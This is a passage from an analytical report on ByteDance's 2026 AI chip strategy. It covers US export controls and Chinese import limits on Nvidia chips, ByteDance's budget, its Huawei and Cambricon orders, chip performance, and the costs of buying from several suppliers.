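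The revenue also limits how much of the token count can be paid video. At Seedance 2.0's March price of 46 yuan per million tokens, the entire 74 million yuan would buy only 1.6 trillion video tokens a day, less than 1% of the total. This excludes video that ByteDance's own apps generate for free.

ByteDance has tried to earn more from each user, which could close the gap. It added shopping features to the chatbot and launched an office product, Doubao Work, in late August. By mid-November it reported 8 million daily users and over 2 billion yuan in annualised business revenue for Doubao Work, though TMTPost notes that many of those customers came from Feishu, ByteDance's existing office software. But raising prices for businesses would be awkward because low prices are a large part of the sales pitch. Volcano Engine advertises Doubao 2.1 Pro as nearly 80% cheaper to use than Anthropic's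 leading models.

That leaves the cost of each token, and small savings add up at this scale. If the app costs 30 million yuan a day, a figure within LatePost's range, a 10% cut would save about 1.1 billion yuan a year. That is almost twice the estimated 600 million yuan price of 50,000 Zhikai chips.

A cheap chip saves money only if it is fast enough. At 12,000 yuan, a chip that processed 1,000 tokens a second continuously for three years would cost 0.13 yuan per million tokens, well below ByteDance's average revenue of 0.41 yuan. At 100 tokens a second, the same chip would cost 1.27 yuan per million, three times that revenue, before servers and electricity.

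## Nvidia chips: US export controls and Chinese purchasing limits

The other reason given for the talks is US export controls, which the Reuters text in The Standard mentions only as background to Beijing's promotion of Chinese chips. In the year before the talks, Washington mostly relaxed its limits on Nvidia's sales to mainland China, and by June 2026 the Chinese government was the main obstacle to those sales. This timing doesn't fit well with the claim that tightening US controls drove ByteDance to Iluvatar CoreX.

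### The limits and the chips Nvidia built to fit them

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls. It rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For Nvidia's A100:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The first US export rule, issued on 7 October 2022, required a licence for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 that could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB a second or more. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800, the same processor with its links slowed to 400 GB a second, and later with the H800, a similarly modified version of the faster H100.

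A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the rule's condition about links between chips, so the A800 and H800 needed licences too. It also added limits on performance per square millimetre of chip, which made it harder to get around the rule with many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density needed a licence.

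The table uses Nvidia's published specifications. The speeds are for the earlier example of a 20-billion-parameter model, with one user and no cache.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Maximum tokens per second | US treatment of sales to mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2 TB/s | 100 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4 TB/s | 200 | Licence required from April 2025 |
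| H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 TB/s | 240 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 36,000 | 8 TB/s | 400 | Licences normally refused |

The H20 does less than half as much arithmetic as the A100 but reads memory twice as fast, so it can generate an answer for a single user twice as fast. The 2023 limits therefore restricted training much more than inference. The H20 is weaker at large batches because its arithmetic becomes the bottleneck when it processes about 37 tokens at once, compared with 156 for the A100.

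In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it also needed a licence to export the H20. Exports stopped, and the administration reversed the halt three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the H20 and AMD's MI308, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*.

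### The 25% fee

President Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025. The clearest result for chips came on 8 December, when, according to JD Supra, Trump announced that the US would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously applied a presumption of denial, under which they normally refused a licence. They now consider applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. The H200 is well within both limits, but Blackwell chips such as the B200 exceed them. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips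 Destined for China* (2026) notes that the change came with new tariffs on chips of the same performance.

The seller has to certify several things:

- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders because of the sale.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer will screen the people who use the chips remotely.
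- An independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample of each shipment before export.

The testing requirement also lets the US government collect a tariff on the chips. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the easier licensing policy covers only exports from the United States, so Nvidia has to import the chips before sending them to China. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the accompanying proclamation, which puts a 25% tariff on such imports when the final customer is abroad. The government probably taxes the imports because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

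### What Beijing did

Chinese officials began to discourage purchases of Nvidia's H20 soon after Washington allowed its sale to China again. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and in August officials urged companies to avoid it.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 was less consistent. Chinese customs blocked the chip in January 2026, when Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered about two million. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was already complaining that China was "rejecting" it. About two weeks after the block, Beijing gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent conditional approval to buy more than 400,000 between them. Reuters, reporting the decision, called Beijing's hesitation the main barrier to shipments until then.

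US approval then became the obstacle. On 3 February, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that a US national security review was holding up exports. Chinese customers were not placing orders because they didn't know whether Nvidia would get licences or on what conditions.

By mid-May the Commerce Department had licensed about ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reports that Nvidia had not delivered any, because Beijing had told companies earlier in the year to pause their orders. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, blamed the Chinese government, saying it wanted to keep investment in its own industry. He had an interest in saying so, but unnamed sources in the Reuters coverage gave much the same account.

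The table sets out who was in the way at each stage.

| Period | United States | China | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to April 2025 | Restricted the fastest chips, allowed weaker versions | No general block | Washington |
| April to July 2025 | Halted H20 sales | No general block | Washington |
| July to December 2025 | Allowed the H20 again | Discouraged H20 purchases | Beijing for the H20, Washington for faster chips |
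| January 2026 | Opened the way for H200 licences | Blocked the H200 at customs, then gave conditional approval | Beijing |
| February to mid-May 2026 | Held H200 exports for a security review | Told companies at some point to pause orders | Washington, at least at first |
| Mid-May to July 2026 | Licensed about ten buyers | Kept orders frozen | Beijing |
| August to October 2026 | Left the licences in place | Admitted small quantities | Beijing |
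| From mid-November 2026 | Restricted remote access to chips abroad | Still withheld approval for large imports | Beijing for existing stock; Nvidia had stopped new shipments |

When Reuters reported on the Iluvatar CoreX talks on 15 June, ByteDance had a US licence to buy 75,000 H200s but lacked the Chinese government's permission to use it. The immediate obstacle to buying those chips was therefore the missing Chinese permission rather than tightening US controls.

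On 31 May, Washington issued guidance tightening the rules for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, which might have pushed ByteDance to do more of its computing in China. But two weeks is very little time to choose a new supplier, test its chips and start negotiating for 50,000 of them. If the *South China Morning Post*'s sources were right that ByteDance had already bought tens of thousands of Iluvatar CoreX chips by 18 June, it probably bought some of them before the guidance.

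The controls still matter as a longer-term cause. The rules for the H20 changed three times between April and August 2025, and a company that plans its data centres years ahead has good reason to want suppliers that don't need an American licence for each sale. According to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*, which summarises a *South China Morning Post* report, ByteDance is turning to Chinese chips both to reduce geopolitical risk and to satisfy Beijing.

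### ByteDance's H200s

ByteDance has a lot to lose from these restrictions. It is the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in China, according to media reports cited in Gordon's *China’s ByteDance could be forced to sell TikTok U.S* (2025). In December 2025, sources told the *Financial Times* that ByteDance might spend more on processors in 2026 if the restrictions on Nvidia eased. SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025) relays this and reports that the company's fallback was to lease more data centre capacity abroad.

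Jeffrey Kessler, the US official responsible for export controls, told Congress on 14 July that "very few" Nvidia H200 chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

In August the *Financial Times* reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia chips. That is 13% of the 75,000 that ByteDance's licence allowed. The newspaper put the allowance at 100,000, but no other source seems to have independently confirmed that figure. Most of each company's allowance has to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

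Even 10,000 H200s cost more than the reported Iluvatar CoreX order. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) gives a price of 437,350 yuan per card from a Chinese university's procurement in October, or about 36 times the average price of a Zhikai chip. At that price, ByteDance's H200s would have cost 4.4 billion yuan, compared with roughly 600 million for 50,000 Zhikai chips. ByteDance must have paid less per card than a university buying two, but even at half the price, its H200s would have cost more than three times as much as the Zhikai order.

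Beijing prefers that the rest go to Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border. Engineers on the mainland can use chips there over a network. The Next Web suggests that Washington's May guidance closed a loophole for data centres in Hong Kong, but US export rules already treat the territory as part of China.

By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* points out that the city lacks the electricity to run the chips that have to stay there. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would draw 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

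The size of this stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. If those sales had covered 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, far less than the roughly $65,000 the university paid. So Nvidia can't have booked most of the stockpile as sales in that quarter. Nvidia or its distributors may still own the chips, or the estimate may be too high.

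Kress also announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping these products to China, but gave no reason. It was unclear whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter excludes Chinese data centre sales, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). The halt came the day after new US restrictions and less than two weeks after the report of the stockpile, so Nvidia could have been reacting to either government or both.

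### What "zero" means

Reuters' June report quotes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that its market share in China had effectively fallen to zero. His statement makes sense only if it refers to new sales of AI chips to the mainland. The same report puts Chinese chipmakers' share of the country's AI server market at nearly 41% in 2025, so foreign suppliers must have had more than half of it that year. Kessler's testimony in July supports Huang's description of 2026.

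The "zero" figure excludes Nvidia chips already running in Chinese data centres, including ByteDance's, as well as smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies buy or rent in other countries. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) mentions that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips.

The figure did not stay at zero, since the $2.4 billion of sales that Kress reported came after Huang's statement. But the halt in November has probably brought new licensed sales back to zero.

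### Data centres abroad

ByteDance has been building computing capacity outside China. The Decoder lists a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland, and Gordon mentions investments in Latin America and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Neither sum shows which chips a site will hold or who will own them, and until November 2026 US rules depended heavily on ownership.

Since 17 November 2023, ByteDance has needed a US licence to buy the chips itself almost anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) confirms that the requirement applies to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so it covers a ByteDance subsidiary in Finland as well as one in Thailand. The January change for the H200 doesn't help ByteDance abroad, because officials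 still presume denial when a Chinese company wants chips for use in a third country.

Many headlines presented the guidance as a new restriction. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* describes it as "extending" the requirement, but the agency says it was restating a 2023 rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved the requirement into the much larger AI Diffusion Rule, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. Exporters therefore had reason to wonder whether the older requirement still applied.

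According to investingLive (2026), the policy analyst Chris McGuire thought some Chinese companies had probably bought Blackwell chips at scale through overseas subsidiaries. This is an informed opinion rather than a count, and it doesn't single out ByteDance. The guidance let data centres keep using chips they had already installed.

The rules treated renting chips differently from buying them. If a Malaysian company bought the chips and ByteDance paid to use them over the internet, ByteDance was not the importer, and its use of them did not make the sale require a licence. Since 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a "significant" amount of computing to a company headquartered in China.

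Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. Dividing by the ratings of individual chips shows how low it is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = about 330 B200s

One of ByteDance's training jobs used 9,600 GPUs, so a data centre useful for training its leading models would far exceed the limit. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites, because it applies to the combined total for data centres that share work over a network.

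The rule also requires a licence for nearly all shipments of advanced chips to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the customer is American. Finland is not on this list, but the remote-access rule applies there too. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Officials will consider applications case by case, so ByteDance could keep some of its capacity.

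The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of social media companies, which could help ByteDance a great deal. The exemption presumably covers the software that chooses videos for TikTok, but it would not cover training or running the Doubao models. The same GPUs can do either job, so operators and US officials will need some way to check how the chips are being used.

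EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry responded to the rule on 17 November by warning of countermeasures. The rule came five months after the June talks, so it can't explain them. If ByteDance loses rented capacity abroad because of the rule, Chinese chips will become more attractive for later orders.

### Did the controls help China's chipmakers?

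Huang argued for years that the controls would hand the Chinese market to local competitors. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding that market was a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The reasoning is that a chipmaker needs large customers as well as good engineers. Customers fund the next design and adapt their software to the chip, but they do neither for local chipmakers while they can easily buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia gains if governments accept this argument.

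ByteDance's behaviour is some evidence that US export controls increased demand for Chinese chips. It had been Nvidia's biggest Chinese customer, and was now negotiating with Iluvatar CoreX, which had sold mainly to government projects. But Beijing kept the H200 out even when Washington was willing to license it, so US controls can't be the only source of that demand. They may have made companies that preferred Nvidia more willing to accept Beijing's policy, since by 2026 nobody could promise them a steady supply of American chips.

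Supporters of the controls care more about the total amount of computing in China than about who supplies it. Abdullahi's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* quotes a critic of the sales who argues that each chip sold to China leaves fewer for American companies and shrinks the US lead. The January rule includes conditions meant to protect American supply, but it can't resolve the concern about the US lead, because any H200 that China would not otherwise have adds to China's computing capacity.

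Chinese buyers appear to be short of computing power. EconoTimes reports a mainland quote for an eight-chip H200 server in late October at about three times the price of a year earlier. This is only a quote, but it and January's reported orders for two million chips suggest that domestic products had not replaced Nvidia's for all buyers.

Introl's article *BIS Reverses Course* estimates that the January rule would let China buy 900,000 H200-class chips, twice its domestic production capacity for 2026. Introl, a data centre services company, is not an ideal source for this estimate, and it is unclear whether the comparison adjusts for the lower performance of most Chinese chips. If it does, Chinese factories could make the equivalent of about 450,000 H200s in 2026, fewer than the number stockpiled in Hong Kong.

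That would support the view that access to Nvidia chips still makes a large difference to China's total computing power. It would also mean that Beijing's import limits caused the biggest avoidable loss of computing power in 2026. The effect of US export controls is clearer for Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company can normally get a licence to buy and which each have more than twice the processing performance of an H200.

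The two arguments are compatible, because restrictions can give Iluvatar CoreX a customer it would not otherwise have won and still leave that customer with less computing power than it wants. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* makes the stronger claim that the controls have widened the computing gap between the US and China. H200 server prices can't show whether this is true, because both governments were restricting supply.

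## ByteDance's 2026 chip budget and its orders from Huawei and Cambricon

ByteDance drew up its 2026 budget without knowing how many Nvidia chips it could buy. People familiar with its plans have since given journalists three different totals, the largest almost three times the smallest. Its reported orders from Huawei and Cambricon are just as uncertain, though they can be checked against both companies' sales figures.

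### The budget

Reuters reported in January 2025 that ByteDance had set aside 150 billion yuan for capital spending that year, about half of it for AI infrastructure outside China, according to SiliconANGLE's *ByteDance sets aside about $20B for AI spending this year* (2025). The *Financial Times* reported the first figure for 2026 in December 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's account of that report, ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan, including about 85 billion on AI processors. The rest presumably covers buildings, power, networks and other server parts.

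The *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance would spend 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips alone in 2026 if China allowed the H200 in, up from 85 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. That figure is higher than the *Financial Times* estimate for processors from all manufacturers, but it may have been a best case, since the *Financial Times* also expected ByteDance to spend more if the restrictions eased. The roughly 10,000 H200s that ByteDance had received by August would have cost less than 5 billion yuan.

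Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, published on 9 May 2026, cited two people who put ByteDance's AI budget at more than 200 billion yuan. One of them attributed the increase partly to rising memory prices, so the extra 25% would not have bought 25% more computing power. ByteDance planned to spend a larger share of the budget on domestic chips than before, but Feng gives no percentage.

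Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was discussing a much larger figure for the year, up to $70 billion (about 470 billion yuan), which would be more than double its 2025 spending. But that is more than three times the 150 billion yuan planned for 2025, so either ByteDance spent well over its plan or Bloomberg's sources were counting more than the earlier reports did.

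In August, ByteDance was still considering the $70 billion figure and had discussed $100 billion for 2027, according to another Bloomberg report relayed by 凤凰网's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026). No later report appears to confirm that it adopted either figure.

| Date of report | Amount for 2026 | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 160 billion yuan | AI infrastructure, including about 85 billion for processors | SiliconANGLE, from the *Financial Times* |
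| 9 May 2026 | over 200 billion yuan | AI infrastructure | Feng |
| 27 May 2026 | up to $70 billion (about 470 billion yuan), under discussion | Capital spending, including data centres | Bloomberg Law |
| 19 August 2026 | $70 billion, still under discussion | The same | 凤凰网, from Bloomberg |

The 200 billion yuan is the safest figure to use, because it is the latest that sources described as a plan.

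ByteDance could probably have afforded a larger chip budget, but finding enough chips was harder. It made about $50 billion in profit in 2025, and The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reports a small decline in the first half of 2026. Banks were also eager to lend. *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026) describes a loan that began at $20 billion and grew by almost half.

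### The Huawei orders

ByteDance placed its first large Huawei order in 2024. It bought more than 100,000 Ascend 910B chips, but Huawei was short of supply and had delivered only about 30% of them when Reuters reported the purchase, according to Wccftech's *ByteDance Reportedly Acquires 100,000 of Huawei’s Ascend 910B AI Chips*.

ByteDance bought almost no Huawei Ascend chips in 2025. TechNode, citing the Chinese semiconductor site Icsmart, reported that year that ByteDance planned to buy more than 40 billion yuan's worth in 2026. It said the initial order was worth tens of billions of yuan and that Huawei would soon start delivering it. TechNode attributed the change to the halt in Nvidia H20 sales in April 2025 and the growth in token use.

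In July 2026 钛媒体 gave a lower total. It reported, without naming a source, that ByteDance had signed an order early in the year for about 250,000 Ascend chips, worth nearly 30 billion yuan. It also cited an industry estimate that ByteDance's purchases from all domestic chip suppliers came to more than 40 billion yuan. The 40 billion may therefore have been either Huawei's share or the total for all domestic suppliers. ByteDance may also have planned to spend 40 billion with Huawei, with the 30 billion order as the first contract.

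The price per chip is a bigger problem:

30 billion yuan ÷ 250,000 = 120,000 yuan

Reuters' *Huawei's AI Chip Earns Credibility with ByteDance, Alibaba Orders* (2026) put the price of Huawei's new chip, the Ascend 950PR, at about 50,000 yuan, or 70,000 yuan for a version with faster memory. At those prices, 250,000 chips would cost between 12.5 and 17.5 billion yuan. A 40 billion yuan order would buy at least 570,000 chips, about three-quarters of the 750,000 that Huawei planned to ship to all customers in 2026.

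The Ascend 950DT, a more expensive chip due in the fourth quarter, would fit better. It has much faster memory, and the research organisation Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000. At that price, 250,000 would cost about 34 billion yuan. But Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei will make only about 320,000 of them in 2026. The AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Сизов (2026) in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*. The 30 billion yuan could also include complete servers and networking equipment, which would raise the cost per chip.

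The date of the order is odd as well. Reuters reported on 27 March, citing sources, that ByteDance planned to order the 950PR after successful tests, and Huawei had sent out the first samples only in January. If ByteDance had already signed for 250,000 chips, they were probably a different model. The older 910C is the obvious candidate, but Reuters wrote in the same report that Huawei had struggled to sell large quantities of it to private technology companies.

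Huawei's revenue forecast makes a large ByteDance order plausible. According to the Financial Times' *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China*, the company expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, based on orders it already had by the spring. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* names ByteDance among the customers. The forecast is about 81 billion yuan, so an order of 30 billion to 40 billion yuan would be 37% to 49% of it. But 250,000 chips would be only 17% of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce, so ByteDance would have to be paying more than twice the average price per chip. The chip count and the 30 billion yuan are each plausible, but they are consistent only if the order includes products other than 950PR cards.

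There is little evidence that ByteDance has received the chips. Huawei planned to start shipping the 950PR in full volume in the second half of 2026, and there is no public count of ByteDance's share. The best evidence is indirect. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report from 2 December, describes Huawei and Cambricon as long-standing suppliers from which ByteDance will keep buying in 2027.

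### The Cambricon orders

In October 2025 the Chinese business magazine Caixin reported that ByteDance had pre-ordered about 200,000 chips from Cambricon. An AI-generated digest beside Caixin Global's *Cambricon Books Another Booming Quarter as Domestic Chip Orders Soar* (2025) gives that number and estimates Cambricon's total shipments for the year at 80,000 at most. The digest is weak evidence, but Tom's Hardware also attributes the figure to Caixin and identifies the chip as the Siyuan 590, one of Cambricon's most advanced. TrendForce's *China’s AI Chip Makers Make Waves* (August 2026) repeats the number and gives no indication of a second order.

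Cambricon is a listed company, so its accounts offer a check that Huawei's do not. The annual report, 寒武纪's *2025年年度报告* (2026) (寒武纪 is Cambricon's Chinese name), shows sales of 117,436 chips and boards in 2025. That is well above Caixin's ceiling but still far below ByteDance's reported order. Revenue was 6.497 billion yuan, which gives an average price:

6.497 billion yuan ÷ 117,436 = about 55,000 yuan

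At that price, 200,000 chips would cost 11 billion yuan, much more than Cambricon earned from all its customers that year.

The company's five largest customers provided 92% of its revenue in 2023, 95% in 2024 and 89% in 2025. It doesn't name them, but it reports its 2025 revenue from four of them, and subtracting those amounts from the total for all five gives the fifth.

| Customer in 2025 | Purchases | Share of revenue | Relationship |
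|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 1.70 billion yuan | 26% | New in 2025 |
| Second | 1.40 billion yuan | 22% | New in 2025 |
| Third | 1.24 billion yuan | 19% | Long-term partner |
| Fourth | 0.76 billion yuan | 12% | New in 2025 |
| Fifth | 0.65 billion yuan | 10% | New in 2025 |

If ByteDance was the largest customer, as most press reports assume, its spending works out to about 31,000 chips at the average price. But Cambricon also sells to server manufacturers, and some of them may have built its chips into machines for ByteDance. ByteDance's purchases could then be spread over several rows of the table or not appear under its own name.

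Cambricon's accounts show that its largest customer bought only 1.7 billion yuan of its products in the whole of 2025. That rules out the popular claim, reported by Tom's Hardware, that a single customer provided roughly 80% of Cambricon's revenue in the first half of that year. TrendForce gives revenue of 5.996 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, up 108%, so revenue a year earlier was about 2.9 billion yuan, and 80% of that is 2.3 billion.

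ByteDance doesn't seem to have paid a deposit for its 200,000 chips either. At the end of 2025, Cambricon held about 611,000 yuan in advance payments from all its customers, roughly the price of eleven chips. The "pre-order" was probably a reservation or a forecast of demand. Cambricon was still preparing for large sales. Its inventory had almost tripled to 4.9 billion yuan, mainly through purchases of raw materials.

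By mid-2026 ByteDance had probably received only part of the order. Cambricon's revenue for the first half of the year equals sales of about 109,000 chips at 55,000 yuan each. Even if ByteDance had bought all of those, plus the 31,000 that Cambricon's largest customer bought in 2025, it would have had about 140,000. Purchases through server makers could raise that total, but ByteDance was not Cambricon's only customer.

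Cambricon hoped to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, according to a Bloomberg figure relayed by Tom's Hardware. Up to 300,000 of them would be the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690. Unless its average price has fallen sharply, Cambricon would have to sell about 390,000 accelerators in the second half to reach that total, more than three times as many as in the first. Cambricon also missed its target of mass-producing the 690 by the end of 2025, and TrendForce cites a rumour that only limited quantities would be ready in the second half of 2026.

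### What the chips can do

The two versions of the Ascend 950 do arithmetic equally fast but differ in memory. The speeds in the table are for the earlier example of a 20-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, with one user and no cache.

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations a second | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | slightly below the 950PR | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 160 |
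| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 80 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 200 |

The 950PR is newer than the 910C but has half its memory bandwidth. According to Epoch AI, China could make very little HBM at the start of 2026, so Huawei used a slower, more plentiful kind of memory and intended the chip for prefill, the phase in which a model reads the prompt.

The batch limit that Zhu and colleagues calculated for the A100 shows why this works. Here each parameter takes one byte and needs two operations per token, so the limit is the chip's speed divided by twice its bandwidth:

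950PR: 1,000 ÷ (2 × 1.6) = about 310 tokens

950DT: 1,000 ÷ (2 × 4) = 125 tokens

A single prompt of 571 tokens, the median in ByteDance's 2025 sample, is enough to keep a 950PR busy. During decode, the chip would have to handle about 310 conversations at once to stay busy, and their caches would have to fit in its memory. The 950DT would need fewer than half as many conversations.

Neither is close to Nvidia's best. The 950DT has similar bandwidth to the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, but about half its arithmetic speed. Nvidia's software probably widens the gap in practice because it uses more of a chip's theoretical speed.

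Reliable specifications for the Siyuan 590 are scarce, but price is a rough guide to its capability. Cambricon's average price of 55,000 yuan is close to the 950PR's and more than four times the average for a Zhikai chip. This suggests that the Siyuan 590 is more capable than the Zhikai, though part of the price difference may exist because Cambricon has more orders than it can fill.

### Who does what

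Lv and Chen described a division of labour in which Ascend chips handle training, Cambricon chips handle harder inference and Zhikai chips handle high-volume traffic. 钛媒体 went further, writing that the 250,000 Ascend chips support all of Doubao's training.

The part about Ascend is doubtful. Most of Huawei's orders for 2026 are for the 950PR, an inference chip, which ByteDance tested and planned to buy. Huawei designed and promoted another chip, the 950DT, for training, but DeepSeek plans to run models on its 160,000 units and still relies on Nvidia for training. The *Financial Times* reports that DeepSeek also did most of the training for its V4 model on Nvidia chips.

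ByteDance has not said publicly which models, if any, it trains on Ascend. According to Wccftech, it planned to train a model on the 910B in 2024, but its papers on large training jobs describe using GPUs. AsiaOne reports that renting Nvidia computing abroad had become crucial for Chinese companies training their most advanced models. ByteDance probably does much of its training this way, in which case Ascend is at most its main domestic option.

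That could change in 2027 if the US rule on remote access takes away much of this capacity. Training would then have to move to chips in China, and the 950DT would be a more natural choice than any Iluvatar CoreX chip.

Cambricon's role as an inference supplier is more plausible, although in its annual report the company describes its current products as suitable for both training and inference. It also lists separate chips in development for training, language-model inference, and inference with images and video. The research firm SemiAnalysis calls Cambricon's chip popular with ByteDance but doesn't say what ByteDance uses it for.

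The division between Cambricon and Zhikai chips makes technical sense because slower chips suit short chats better than long reasoning, but it is an inference from the hardware and press descriptions. ByteDance has not published a breakdown of its traffic by chip.

### Why buy from several suppliers

Security of supply is the most convincing reason, given ByteDance's experience. Huawei had delivered less than a third of the 910B order by the time of the report, Cambricon's entire 2025 output was smaller than ByteDance's reported reservation, and the 690 was late. A buyer with three suppliers can shift some orders to the others when one falls behind.

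Buying from both Huawei and Cambricon gives ByteDance limited protection, because both suppliers depend on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and compete for its production lines. SemiAnalysis points out that when Huawei makes more chips in its own factories, SMIC has more capacity for Cambricon. Having two suppliers helps if one has a faulty design or favours another customer, but it doesn't help much if SMIC's output falls short.

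Bargaining power matters more with small suppliers than with Huawei, which had $12 billion of orders by the spring and little reason to offer discounts. Iluvatar CoreX needed a famous customer, which may explain the favourable price that Liu and Cao reported. Tencent has taken the opposite approach with Enflame, a chipmaker in which it owns about 20%. By 2025 Tencent provided 84% of Enflame's revenue, according to 钛媒体. This gives Tencent a lot of influence over Enflame, but Tencent could also lose a lot if Enflame's next chip is poor.

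Each type of chip ByteDance adds requires separate engineering work. Cambricon's processors have their own instruction set, programming language, compiler and mathematical library, and Huawei's use a separate software system called CANN. Cambricon's software accepts models written in PyTorch, the standard framework, so ByteDance doesn't have to rewrite a whole model. Its engineers still have to tune the most heavily used calculations for each chip, check that the answers remain correct and repeat much of this work when the model changes. The *Financial Times* reports complaints that CANN is so hard to use that it greatly increases customers' operating costs.

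Most of this cost is the same whether ByteDance buys ten thousand chips or a million. Suppose it needs 100 engineers for each type, an illustrative number, and pays them 705,500 yuan a year, the average for Cambricon's research staff:

100 × 705,500 yuan = about 71 million yuan a year

That is 0.2% of a 30-billion-yuan Huawei order and 0.6% of an 11-billion-yuan Cambricon order, but 12% of the estimated 600 million yuan for 50,000 Zhikai chips. Over three years it would be more than a third of that estimate.

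Mixed hardware also wastes capacity. If ByteDance has prepared a model only for Ascend, idle Cambricon chips can't run it when demand rises, so each group of chips needs its own spare capacity. A third supplier is worthwhile only if its chips are cheap enough to offset these costs or the first order leads to much larger orders.

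## Iluvatar CoreX: its chips, its finances and the ByteDance order

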